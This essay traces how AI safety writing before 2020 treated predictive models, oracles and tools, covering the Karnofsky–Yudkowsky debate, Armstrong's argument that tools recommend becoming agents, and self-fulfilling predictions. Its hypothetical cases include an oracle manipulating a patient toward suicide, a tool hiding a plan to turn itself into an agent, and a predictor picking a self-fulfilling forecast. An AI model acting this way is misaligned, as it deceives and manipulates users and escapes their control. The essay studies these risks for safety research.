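# How AI safety writing before 2020 treated predictive and self-supervised models

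## Predictive models and the words oracle, tool and agent

A predictive model, or predictor, is a system trained to give accurate probabilities or estimates for data it has not been shown. For example, a spam filter estimates how likely a new email is to be junk. A language model, the kind of system behind present-day chatbots, is also a predictor, and in its basic form it estimates the next word of a text. AI safety is the field that studies how advanced AI could do serious harm and how to prevent it. Before 2020, most of its literature was about agents, which pursue goals by acting on the world, rather than predictors.

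Before 2020, AI safety writers discussed predictors as "oracles" that would only answer questions, "tools" that would only display options and, from 2019, "self-supervised learners", a name taken from the training method. Some of them thought such systems safer than agents. Language models then became the basis of the most powerful AI, which raises the awkward question of whether the field's view of predictors led it to neglect them.

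### Learning from hidden words

In self-supervised learning, developers hide part of the data and train a model to predict it from the rest. For example, if they hide the last word of "The rock hit the ground", the model receives "The rock hit the" and returns a probability for every word in its vocabulary, perhaps 0.4 for "ground", 0.1 for "window" and almost zero for "because". The text already contains the answer, so nobody has to label it, and the supply of training material is close to unlimited. According to Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5, the text corpus contains more than 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), including some material for reinforcement learning.

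Some self-supervised models receive the words on both sides of the gap. Language models of the GPT type receive only the words before it, and training takes each word of the text in turn as the hidden one. The penalty for a text, called the loss, is the sum of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came:

loss = −log p(w₁) − log p(w₂ | w₁) − … − log p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

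With invented probabilities and natural logarithms, the five-word sentence works out like this:

| Word | Probability given the words before it | Minus log probability |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| rock | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| hit | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| the | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| ground | 0.4 | 0.92 |

The total is about 15.4, or 3.1 per word. Raising *e* to that average gives the "perplexity", here about 22. This means that, on average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 22 equally likely words. Gradient descent then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly, in the direction that would have made the actual words more probable. A model that gave "ground" a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.4 would have a loss 0.69 lower.

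The logarithm also makes honest probabilities the best policy. Suppose "ground" follows those four words 70 percent of the time. A model that puts its probability at exactly 0.7 pays 0.61 on average for predicting whether "ground" comes next. One that puts it at 0.95 pays 0.93, because the misses cost so much. (The arithmetic assumes that the prediction has no influence on which word comes next. For a finished text that is true. For a published forecast it may not be.)

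In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, Steven Byrnes (2019) used the example of a film of a falling rock to explain why learning to predict might produce something that looks like understanding. A model that predicts later frames well has to reflect the fact that rocks stop at the ground. Byrnes took the term "self-supervised" from Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, who compared this kind of learning to a cake and reinforcement learning to the cherry on top.

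Developers still use the loss to measure progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers and setting safety standards, and released OpenAI's figures. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found from those figures that the logarithm of perplexity on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that.

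### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a system on the consequences of what it does. The system receives a description of its situation, acts and collects a reward, and training changes it so as to obtain more reward. Formally, the aim is to find a policy, meaning a rule that turns situations into actions, with the highest expected total reward:

maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

The expectation is over the sequences of events that the policy itself brings about. A chess program may get no reward until the game ends. If giving up a queen on move 20 tends to lead to a win on move 60, training makes that sacrifice more likely.

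A language model in predictive training works through text that people wrote and collected beforehand, so its predictions cannot change the text to make it easier to predict. If it puts most of its probability on "window" and the next word is "ground", its loss goes up, but the text stays the same. In chess, every move changes the position that the program faces next, and training rewards it for reaching favourable positions. Byrnes wrote that reinforcement learning optimises a world model together with the output channel through which it acts, whereas self-supervised learning yields little more than the world model, and any output channel that people attach later played no part in the training.

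This separation holds only during training, and only if developers maintain it. When a language model writes text, software picks a word according to the predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so outputs become inputs. Developers can also keep training a model on new web pages, some of them written by people who have read its earlier output. Byrnes's safety argument required developers to fix the data and their order before training starts.

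### Agent, oracle and tool

An **agent** is a system that chooses its outputs for the effects it expects them to have. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, offer a test that researchers could in principle apply to a neural network's internals. The network must represent outcomes that its behaviour could influence and predictions about which plans lead to which outcomes. It must also consistently use both to choose actions that it predicts will bring about some favoured set of outcomes, which Ngo and colleagues call the network's goals.

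An **oracle** is a proposed advanced AI that affects the world only by answering questions. Contributors to LessWrong, a web forum that hosted much of this discussion, credit the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky proposed the **tool** as an alternative to the agent. A tool, in his sense, calculates and displays options but has no goal of its own and takes no action.

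"Oracle" describes the channel between a system and the world, while "agent" describes how the system selects what goes through that channel, so one system can be both. If a mayor asked how to reduce traffic deaths, a tool would list measures with an estimated effect for each, and an oracle would answer the question. If the oracle chose its wording to get the mayor to act, it would also be an agent, even though it did nothing except answer.

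The training method does not settle whether a model is an agent either. Reinforcement learning is an obvious way to get an agent because it rewards effects. But Ngo and colleagues leave open the possibility that networks trained only by self-supervised learning also develop goals in their sense, since language models learn partly by imitating people who have goals.

A base model, which is a language model that has had only predictive training, continues text, so it is not quite an oracle. Given an exam question, it may assign a high probability to a second exam question instead of an answer, because exam papers often list one question after another. Byrnes noted that such a system also tends to predict what a fallible person would say on a topic, even when the user wants the truth. Turning a predictor into an oracle takes further work, and the safety of the result depends partly on how people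 do it.

### From letter counts to GPT-3

Research on text prediction began long before concern about its safety. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated how predictable printed English is, using tables of letter frequencies and people's guesses at the next letter of a passage. In 2015 Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, popularised neural networks that predicted text one character at a time. When trained on Shakespeare, they produced speeches that were laid out correctly but made almost no sense. A 2016 Google paper on the limits of language modelling still justified better language models largely by their benefits to speech recognition and translation.

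OpenAI released the first GPT in 2018, having trained it to predict the text of several thousand books and then adapted it separately to each task. GPT-2 followed in February 2019, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). It wrote coherent paragraphs and could translate and summarise a little without being trained specifically for either. GPT-3, in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and could often do a task when given a few examples before the question.

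Anyone discussing oracles in 2012 had no working system that resembled one, and GPT-2 appeared less than eleven months before 2020 began, so the dates matter for judging what people wrote.

Leading laboratories in 2026 still begin by training a predictor on a very large amount of data. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards most other methods as ways of harnessing the intelligence this step produces. The laboratories then use reinforcement learning, which, according to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, teaches the company's models to reason before they answer.

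### Four claims about predictors

Later discussion often treats "they thought language models were just predictors" as a single belief. It contains at least four:

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| A pure predictor has no goals. | Theoretical arguments about what predictive training favours; experiments on trained models |
| A pure predictor is harmless. | Mathematical models of predictions that change their own outcome; experiments; experience of how people use predictors |
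| Prediction is an unlikely route to powerful AI. | Forecasts from the time, set against what developers went on to build |
| Predictors need little study. | The publication record; participants' accounts of how they chose their work |

Byrnes shows how far these can come apart in one person. In 2019 he argued that a system built purely by self-supervised learning, under strict conditions, would not plan towards effects in the real world. That comes close to the no-goals claim. He did not infer that the system would be harmless. By "safe" he meant only the absence of such planning, which he called the worst thing that could go wrong but not the only one. He considered self-supervised learning a live possibility as a route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better, though he thought that merely enlarging the existing type of network was a less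 likely way to get there than finding new designs. And he called the safety questions neglected and asked others to join in. (He later added notes saying that he had lost some of his confidence in the argument, and his enthusiasm for the approach.)

Other combinations are just as coherent. A chemist may be sure that a model for predicting how poisonous molecules are has no goals and will never become a general intelligence, yet consider it dangerous, and therefore worth careful study, because a poisoner could use it to search for poisons. Someone else might expect language models to become powerful, goal-directed and dangerous, but think it pointless to study them until stronger ones exist.

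This matters for the charge of neglect, because believing that predictors have no goals or are harmless is a weak reason not to study them. If a predictor were a harmless route to powerful AI, safety researchers would have had an excellent reason to work on it, since they could have urged developers to take that route. Believing that predictors could not lead to powerful AI would be a much better reason to ignore them. Evidence that researchers thought oracles safe therefore does little by itself to explain why they studied other things. An explanation would also need evidence of what kinds of systems they expected powerful AI to be built from.

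The evidence is also uneven. Experiments can test whether a given network meets a definition of having goals, but a result for GPT-2 may not hold for a larger model. Events have settled much of the question about the route to powerful AI, though some of it remains open to dispute. Byrnes had written about a system trained by self-supervised learning alone and left systems that add some reinforcement learning to later work, but laboratories built the mixed kind. Writers who expected little from prediction were wrong, while those who expected it to need reinforcement learning as well have a fair case.

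The belief that predictors need little study is the hardest to document, because people seldom publish arguments for not studying a subject. Counting papers can show that few safety researchers worked on language models before 2020, but this could be for several reasons, including that the models were weak, that there were few safety researchers, or that they were trained in other areas. Most participants who have described their thinking at the time did so after GPT-3, when they already knew that language models had turned out to matter.

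## The dispute over oracle AI and tool AI, 2008 to 2014

Between 2008 and 2014, a few writers publicly debated whether advanced AI would be safe if it only answered questions or displayed plans. Their exchanges are the closest thing to a direct record of what kinds of systems safety writers then expected powerful AI to be. Much of the debate concerned the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit (since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) that wanted to learn how to build "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals are good for people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, thought that building an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, would avoid little of that problem. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought the institute had overlooked a much safer kind of software.

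### Why answering a question might need goals

In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008) addressed a suggestion he had heard many times, to build a superintelligence that only answers questions and so does not need any goals. He replied that "the AI needs goals in order to decide how to think".

Yudkowsky argued that a machine needs optimisation to answer hard questions, because it has to steer towards a very small target. It could print an astronomical number of things, and nearly all of them would be useless as answers. To find a good answer, it has to choose what to learn, what to keep from its observations and which methods to try. It also has to become intelligent in the first place, which Yudkowsky expected it to do by improving its own code. Random changes to its memory would almost never achieve any of this. He thought that powerful optimisation was frightening in anything that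 did not share human values.

He suggested that people overlook the steering because answering feels effortless. Someone who hears "What time is it?" and says "7:30" is not aware of pursuing a goal. But they wanted to answer, and to do so they turned their head, a skill they learned as a baby, and looked at a watch they had bought for the purpose.

A pocket calculator hits a narrow target whenever it prints the right product, but nobody thinks it has a goal. Yudkowsky's worry follows only if the machine steers events outside itself, such as by obtaining more computers in order to answer better. That is plausible for the machine he had in mind, which planned its own learning. It is less obvious for a language model. The model's answers are just as improbable as the oracle's, but much of the steering happens during training, when gradient descent does the searching, and the finished network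 runs a fixed calculation for each word.

Yudkowsky also raised an objection that does not depend on goals. An oracle that could answer every question could write the code for an AI that always does the right thing, so building such an oracle cannot be easier than solving the problem of Friendly AI. The argument applies only to an oracle that can answer every question, and a weaker one might still be useful.

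In the comments he wrote that "every year or so" he reconsidered how much safety an oracle would provide, because Nick Bostrom considered the idea potentially important. He did not say that oracles were impossible.

### A very large compression program

The comments on the essay came closer to present-day language models than the essay did. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed a machine more passive than Yudkowsky's oracle. It would take in data and combine it into one huge probability distribution, which people could then consult, for instance to look up the probability of a future event given some other event. He compared it to GZIP, a common file-compression program, and reminded readers that compression and prediction are the same thing.

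Prediction and compression are the same because a compressor saves space by giving shorter codes to more probable symbols. A symbol with probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits to store, which is a language model's loss in different units. If a model gives the word "ground" a probability of 0.4, storing the word takes about 1.3 bits, compared with about 0.3 bits at a probability of 0.8.

Another commenter objected that accurate beliefs are a narrow target like any other, so the machine would still try to get more resources. Legg did not see why it would, since somebody puts data in, the program updates its probabilities, and then it halts. But he thought the machine would be dangerous "once you put people into the equation", and worried that users would soon modify it to collect its own data.

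In the later comments on *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky and Legg discussed how the machine would find its predictions. Yudkowsky asked Legg to suppose that it searched through arbitrary programs and found one that predicted extremely well because it contained a self-improving AI. Legg accepted that this could be a problem, but said his own machine would be more like an advanced version of context tree weighting, a method that predicts the next symbol by averaging over many guesses about how much of the preceding data matters. Yudkowsky then asked whether it could infer Newton's laws. If it couldn't, he said, it fell well short of what he meant by an oracle, and he wondered what substantial role it could play on the way to superintelligence. Legg guessed that the basic version couldn't infer the laws, but that with other statistical methods its predictions might approximate their effect.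 He suggested using it in financial markets, where the investor Jim Simons had made $3 billion the year before with the help of computers that looked for patterns.

These questions put Legg in a difficult position. A predictor simple enough to be obviously passive looked too weak to matter, while one strong enough to matter seemed to need a search through programs that might turn up anything. Language models fit neither description well. Training searches through an enormous family of calculations, but only those that a network of a given size and design can perform, and the network does a fixed amount of computation for each word. Only experiments could show how much such a network could learn, and in 2008 nobody had computers powerful enough to run them. Text was not the obvious thing to try either, and Legg and Yudkowsky took their examples from physics and finance.

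Legg was not entirely sure of his own position either, and wrote in the same discussion that the line between a giant GZIP and a system that treats its surroundings as a computing resource "might be very thin". Denis Bider, another commenter, wanted to remove the motivation from an intelligent system and keep the part that helps people make sense of data, and he called the result a tool.

### Google Maps as a model for advanced AI

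Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, developed the same idea at length while explaining why he would not recommend donating to the institute. A LessWrong user reposted the relevant part as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012). Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could. It scores many possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings, and the program has no goal that tricking the driver would serve.

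Karnofsky then reduced tools and agents to two instructions each:

| | Instruction 1 | Instruction 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data | Show people that action, its likely effects and the alternatives |
| Agent | Calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data | Carry out the action |

Neither of the tool's instructions is to maximise anything in the world, so Karnofsky thought it was a category error to describe such a program as wanting something. The tool could misinterpret a question and rank a bad option first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception.

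Karnofsky insisted that tool AI was not an oracle as the institute understood the word. In the discussions he had read, an oracle was an agent that was either locked in a box or given a utility function that made it want to answer helpfully. (A utility function is a rule that scores every outcome by how desirable it is.) *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle only by how it interacts with the world, and concludes that it might be safer than unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. Karnofsky thought the paper assumed an oracle would be an agent. He made the same complaint about a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro, which includes goals and action in its definition of AI.

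The complaint is partly justified. *Oracle AI*, a reference page on LessWrong, derives its main category of oracles from the premise that "true AIs are goal-oriented agents", which settles by definition much of what Karnofsky wanted to discuss. But two months before Karnofsky's essay appeared, Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, had published *A taxonomy of Oracle AIs* (2012), which considered advisors, question-answerers and predictors, including versions that supposedly had no goals. He concluded that many of the proposals were either unsafe or as difficult to build safely as a Friendly AI.

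Karnofsky wanted tools to be the "default picture" of how artificial general intelligence would work, not just a possibility. He argued that practically all existing software could run as a tool, and that such software kept becoming better than people in new areas. IBM's question-answering system Watson had played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as an agent, but it could just as easily have listed its top answers with a score for each. He also suspected, though without great confidence, that intelligence always involves considering and scoring actions before carrying any of them out. If so, programmers could write the code that scores actions and leave out the code that carries them out.

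### A predictor inside a planner

Karnofsky had already written out the design as a program in 2011, in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to the institute. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, published the emails that followed their call along with a paraphrase of the call itself. In simplified notation, the program looks like this:

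```
U = a utility function built from the user's request
for each action a in the list of possible actions:
    outcome = predict(a, data)
    score = U(outcome)
    if score is the best so far, remember a
report the remembered action
```

The first line turns a request into a way of scoring outcomes. Karnofsky assumed that this step would require about as much understanding of language as a person has. The loop then goes through a fixed list of actions. For each one, `predict` estimates the outcome from a fixed set of data too large for any person to read. The next two lines score that outcome and keep the best action found so far. `report` then presents the best action through an interface like Google Maps. The interface breaks the plan into parts and shows what to expect at different times and under different conditions.

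Suppose a traveller wants to reach the airport quickly, and `predict` gives 50 minutes for the train, 35 for a taxi and 70 for the bus. If `U` subtracts one point per minute, the scores are −50, −35 and −70. The program reports the action *a* that maximises U(predict(*a*, data)), which here is the taxi.

Prediction is therefore one function among several. The other functions make up a planner, which has an aim and compares ways to achieve it. Karnofsky thought `predict` was the only function that had to go beyond what people and computers could already do, so nearly all of the intelligence was in a function that had no aim of its own.

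Five days earlier he had described an even simpler program with two lines. One line computed a prediction for a hypothetical action, and the other printed it. That is close to a pure predictor. He thought it would count as a general intelligence if it predicted as well as people do but with better hardware and more data. He called it "an enormously dangerous entity" because its owner could use it to achieve almost any aim. He worried more about someone using it to take control of the world than about the program acting by itself.

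Tallinn was mainly concerned about `predict`, which he called "a rug" that hid all the potential problems, because a function that can predict anything must be able to do whatever a general intelligence can do. He asked how anyone could be sure that such a calculation had no side effects. Karnofsky answered that people estimate the consequences of actions without performing them, and he did not see why a computer's calculation should interfere with the world. Tallinn also pointed out that a trivial "master" program could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next step towards a fixed goal and taking that step. Karnofsky agreed that this would probably work.

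In his emails with Tallinn, Karnofsky expected people to build the predictor by understanding how humans make predictions and then implementing "a 'pure' form of it" on a computer. He doubted that a machine could acquire general intelligence by trial and error, because that seemed to require a perfect simulation of the real world. He noted that even chess programs had become superhuman mostly because people wrote the right algorithm. Tallinn thanked him for "a scenario that i hadn't even considered". In summarising the proposal, Tallinn wrote that it would not involve unsupervised learning (learning from data without labels), the category in which researchers then usually placed self-supervised learning.

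### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied to Karnofsky on LessWrong in June 2012, with help from Muehlhauser and the researcher Carl Shulman. He criticized the parts of the program that Karnofsky had treated as easy.

Yudkowsky started with the loop. Google Maps does not check every route, because there are too many, and there are far more possible plans for curing a disease. A real planner must use shortcuts, so the plans it finds depend on those shortcuts as well as on its utility function. His example was Rubik's Cube. Mathematicians took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. They did this by discovering the structure of the problem and writing new software to exploit it. A planner that outdid them would have to do its own research, which would make it much less like a route finder.

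In Yudkowsky's count, Karnofsky's design had four "magical" components, by which he meant that nobody had explained how they worked:

- a way to understand what the user wants;
- a model of the world that gives the consequences of actions;
- a planner that finds good actions without trying them all;
- a way to explain the chosen plan to the user.

He thought explaining a plan was harder than it looked. If someone asks why a chess computer chose a pawn move, the true answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planner proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein will fold as predicted. After a dozen answers they have to take on faith, the designers might decide to require that plans be understandable.

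Yudkowsky used a reader's example to show what could then go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine replies that he will certainly die of it soon, and that this report is 99.999 percent reliable. It has predicted that the patient will respond by killing himself, which meets its criterion because it gets rid of the disease at no cost.

The machine in this example selects the report by its effect on the patient. Google Maps, by contrast, picks a route by travel time and then draws it, without choosing the drawing that will most influence the driver. If a machine has to make a person understand something, an obvious design is to have it model the person and test different explanations on the model. The explanation is then an action chosen for its effect, which makes the program an agent. Changing the selection criterion creates other problems. If the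 machine scores only how good the final outcome is, it may say something false that leads people to that outcome. If it scores how happy the user is, it may try to persuade the user to take drugs.

Yudkowsky argued that an oracle and an agent would both need a model of the world, a way to locate the user within it and a criterion that did not go wrong under pressure, so the people who had studied these problems for agents would be needed for oracles too. He compared Karnofsky to someone who believes that a specialist in optimising orange sales could not do the same for bananas. He also denied that tools were an obvious idea, since John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and other well-known figures in AI had not proposed them. He added that a lot of software acts without asking anyone. A car applies its stability control without first displaying a suggestion, and trading programs place orders too quickly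 for a person to approve them.

The reply is convincing about Karnofsky's program as written, since no computer could run that loop over every possible plan and nobody had a working `report` function. The patient example is weaker evidence against tools in general. It needs a machine that chooses explanations by their effects, and Karnofsky's tool had instructions to summarise a calculation, not to bring about a belief. So the disagreement comes down to whether a machine can explain a complicated plan well *without* choosing its words for their effect on the listener. Yudkowsky thought that people probably do choose their words this way, even when talking does not feel like pursuing a goal. Language models suggest another possibility, which neither of them raised. A base model can produce a clear explanation because the text it learned from contains many clear explanations. (Developers who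 go on to train it on users' ratings are back with Yudkowsky's problem, because ratings reward effects on people.)

### The argument from separate steps

Karnofsky's best argument started from an assumption of the institute's own Friendly AI research, that programmers would one day be able to write a carefully designed utility function into an advanced AI. He reasoned that anyone with that much control over a program could also replace the instruction to carry out the best action with an instruction to display it. If programmers lacked such control, perhaps because they had copied a human brain without understanding it, they could not install a utility function either, and research on Friendliness would not help them. He asked which designs would let people choose an AI's goals but prevent them from making it a tool.

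Supporters of the institute had given Karnofsky three answers. Some expected advanced AI to arise by rewriting its own code, and thought this would inevitably produce an agent. Karnofsky replied that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and become a better tool. Others said that a tool would need to gather data, and that gathering data is a kind of action. He answered that it could work with the data it had, and recommend collecting more where that would help. A third group thought that people would build agents anyway in a race for power. He conceded that this might be true, but argued that anyone reckless enough to do so was unlikely to slow down and apply a theory of Friendliness, so the world would need security measures instead.

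Yudkowsky did not name a design of the kind Karnofsky had asked for. His nearest answer is the argument about explanations, which implies that "display the plan" may be a much harder instruction to write than it sounds. That is a good reason to expect trouble with tools, but it gives little reason to prefer agents, because an agent with the same planner and the same flawed criterion would have the same defects and would act on them without waiting for approval. A commenter under *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"* (2012), apparently Yudkowsky, accepted part of this, saying he did not mean to "completely deny the existence of a safety differential", only to deny that designing safe mathematics is much easier for a tool.

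The reply also leaves open whether advanced AI has to be an agent. Yudkowsky's examples of cars and trading programs show what people find convenient to build. Karnofsky had asked why a tool could not work, and Yudkowsky's answer was fairly cautious. He thought it unlikely, but not impossible, that people could build a smarter-than-human oracle that did not improve itself.

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky continued the argument in the comments, where Karnofsky tried to restate his idea using AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. AIXI predicts its future observations by weighing every program that could have produced its past ones, then takes the action with the highest expected reward. Karnofsky wanted to keep the predictions but print the recommended action instead of taking it. Yudkowsky objected that AIXI predicts only its own inputs, and that the programs behind those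 predictions might represent the world in ways no person could recognise. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps does not think like a person either, yet its designers had found a way to make its output clear. Yudkowsky answered with the winning entry in a Netflix competition to predict film ratings, which blended 107 algorithms and produced recommendations that were hard to explain. He also told Karnofsky to "go train a neural network" and then ask why it classified something as it did.

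Trained networks came up in the dispute as an example of systems that nobody could read. Later AI resembled this example more than the transparent reasoning Karnofsky hoped for. The difficulty of reading networks also counts against Yudkowsky's own programme, since developers who cannot find the scoring step in a network cannot write a utility function into it either. Part of Karnofsky's argument still holds, because developers decide whether to connect a network's outputs to anything.

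### Tools that recommend agents

Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who co-wrote *Thinking inside the box*, accepts the idea of a tool AI for the sake of argument in *Tools want to become agents* (Armstrong 2014). He imagines asking the tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with the resources its owner controls. Those resources include money, energy and the tool itself, which is the most capable problem-solver available. For almost any goal, he argues, the best plan is therefore to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This step might not be explicit in the plan. It could be a side effect, or the plan could lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

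One commenter objected that a tool told to make a million paperclips and stop would not recommend an agent that never stops. Armstrong answered that "suggest a plan and stop" limits what the tool does but not what its plan contains. Another commenter wanted people to give a technical account of when a tool becomes an agent before building scenarios on the idea. Armstrong agreed that his was a toy example and that the real question was how far it generalized.

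This is persuasive as an argument about plans, because delegation is often the most efficient way to get something done. Gwern Branwen (2016) later made a broader case for the advantages of agents in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. But Armstrong's title overstates what his example supports. If a tool ranks "make me an agent" first, its owner can read that advice and reject it. Armstrong added that the tool might conceal this part of the plan, depending on the preferences its programmers had given it, but that reintroduces the motivation that Karnofsky had left out. Without that motivation, the danger is that people accept the advice. The argument also requires a system that searches for the best plan, which a text predictor does not do unless it has learned to in training.

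Bostrom discussed both oracles and tools in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014), a book that made the risks of advanced AI known to a much wider public. In 2011 Tallinn had described three other classes from the draft alongside which tools now appeared: oracles that answer questions, genies that carry out commands and sovereigns that pursue open-ended goals. Bostrom saw attractions in oracles. Their goal could be comparatively simple, such as giving truthful, unmanipulative answers and otherwise affecting the world as little as possible. But an oracle would give enormous power to whoever controlled it, and might offer little protection if that person was foolish or malicious.

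Bostrom was less favourable to tools. He argued that ordinary software is safe to treat as a tool largely because it is not capable enough to do much harm when it goes wrong. A superintelligent search for solutions might return one that met the stated criterion in a way nobody intended. The search might also become so sophisticated that it planned its own work and began to behave like an agent. Bostrom suggested that it may be better to build an agent on purpose than to let agency emerge haphazardly from a powerful search. His argument, like Yudkowsky's in 2008, depends on the system searching for solutions, and it gave readers who accepted it a reason to study agents even if developers were building tools.

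### Who believed what

The dispute was about oracles and tools, so the four claims about predictors need some adapting to apply to it. The table gives each writer's position on the systems he discussed.

| Writer | It has no goals | It is harmless | It is an unlikely route to powerful AI | It needs little study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Rejected for superintelligent oracles | Rejected | Leaned towards this for oracles that do not improve themselves | Rejected; oracles needed the same specialists as agents |
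| Legg | Accepted for a simple predictor, with some doubt | Rejected, because of what people would do with it | No stated view | No stated view |
| Karnofsky | Accepted for tools | Rejected, because of misuse | Rejected; tools were the default | Rejected for the choice between tools and agents |
| Armstrong | Accepted for the sake of argument | Rejected | No stated view | Rejected in practice, since he published on oracles |
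| Bostrom | Doubted for very capable tools | Rejected | No clear view | Rejected in practice, since he published on oracles |

None of the five writers thought such systems harmless, and the two who were most confident that the systems would lack goals worried about the people using them. This is evidence against the theory that safety researchers neglected predictors because they thought them benign. The texts better fit the explanation that the institute's writers expected any AI powerful enough to matter to plan, search and improve itself. They would then have seen a mere predictor as either too weak to worry about or a component of another system.

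In his emails to Tallinn, Karnofsky also argued that research which becomes useful only when general AI arrives is probably a waste of time, because people will have much better tools for doing it by then. This reason for inaction is unrelated to prediction and applies equally to oracle, tool and agent AI.

Karnofsky's tool shares some features with a base model, meaning a model trained to predict text. Both work from fixed data, produce something for people to read, and act only if someone connects them to something else. But people were supposed to design the tool's algorithm by understanding human thought, and the tool explicitly scored actions against a goal. A base model has no separate list of actions and no programmer-written utility function. Even its resemblance to `predict` is loose, because a base model predicts what people would write, not what will actually happen. Legg's giant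 compressor is a closer match, but it appeared only in a comment thread. Later writers disagree about how well Karnofsky's forecast has held up, partly because present-day systems combine prediction with other kinds of training.

On the 2011 call, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, said that a company such as Google or Facebook might soon have insights that changed everyone's opinion about the nature of intelligent systems. He thought the concepts of friendly and unfriendly AI would most likely not apply to what actually happened. Karnofsky also considered it a strong possibility that the discussion's framework was wrong.

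Published arguments can show that an idea was in circulation by a certain date and which objections its critics thought worth making. They are poor evidence of how many people agreed, because nearly all of this material comes from a handful of writers around one small institute, and the most prolific of them may not have been typical even there. A reader of the published texts alone would also underestimate how much thought the subject had already received. Muehlhauser, who read a draft of Karnofsky's critique, replied that the institute had not answered some of its complaints "in clear argumentative writing", including the part about tools. Yudkowsky wrote that he had thought a good deal about what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion, but had not made much progress on stating it precisely. The texts are also poor evidence of how researchers spent their time, since a person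 can believe that oracles deserve study and still work on something else.

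## Mathematical models and simulations of predictions that affect their own outcome

Stuart Armstrong studied a problem that arises even if an oracle's only goal is accuracy. He imagined a rich donor who is willing to give up to £2,000,000 to a cause and has already written a cheque for £1,000,000. The donor asks the recipients to predict the gift, then tears up the cheque and writes one for £1 less than the prediction. A forecast of £1,000,000 is wrong by £1, and so is a forecast of £999,999. The only accurate forecast is £0, because the donor cannot give less than nothing. If the donor adds £1 instead, the only accurate forecast is the £2,000,000 maximum.

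The size of the original cheque does not affect either answer. Even if the donor adjusted the forecast by a penny instead of a pound, an accurate forecaster would still end up at one extreme or the other because of how the donor reacts to forecasts.

### Fixed points

Let f(p) be the outcome once people know the prediction p, or the average outcome if chance plays a part. A prediction is self-confirming if f(p) = p, and mathematicians call such a value a fixed point of f. The first donor's rule is f(p) = p − 1, with a floor at zero, and its only fixed point is £0.

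Economists had worried about this long before anyone discussed oracles. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economics and statistics alone, because any authoritative forecast would change the behaviour it described. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome depends continuously on it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, retell the proof. Suppose that outcomes lie between 0 and 1. Then f(0) cannot be below 0 and f(1) cannot be above 1, so the difference f(p) − p starts at zero or higher and ends at zero or lower. If f has no jumps, the difference must be exactly zero somewhere in between. (Researchers in machine learning now call predictions "performative" when they influence what they predict.)

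If the outcome jumps as the forecast changes, there may be no accurate forecast. Armstrong's example is a donor who gives £1 more than any forecast up to £1,999,999, but nothing if the forecast is higher.

There can also be several fixed points. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and whose readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. In the paper's formula, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent each make a run exactly as likely as forecast. If the AI had to choose among these three by the logarithmic loss used for language models, it would expect a loss of about 0.33 at 10 or 90 percent and 0.67 at 60 percent. It would therefore avoid 60 percent but have no preference between 10 percent, where the bank probably survives,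 and 90 percent, where it probably fails.

This freedom to choose still concerns people who want to build safe predictors. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a non-agentic "Scientist AI", concedes that even a purely predictive system may in effect choose which self-fulfilling prophecy to give. Two later papers try to take this choice away from the predictor. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) has the oracle answer with a set of values instead of a single one. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), software outside the predictor selects a fixed point by explicit criteria that people can audit.

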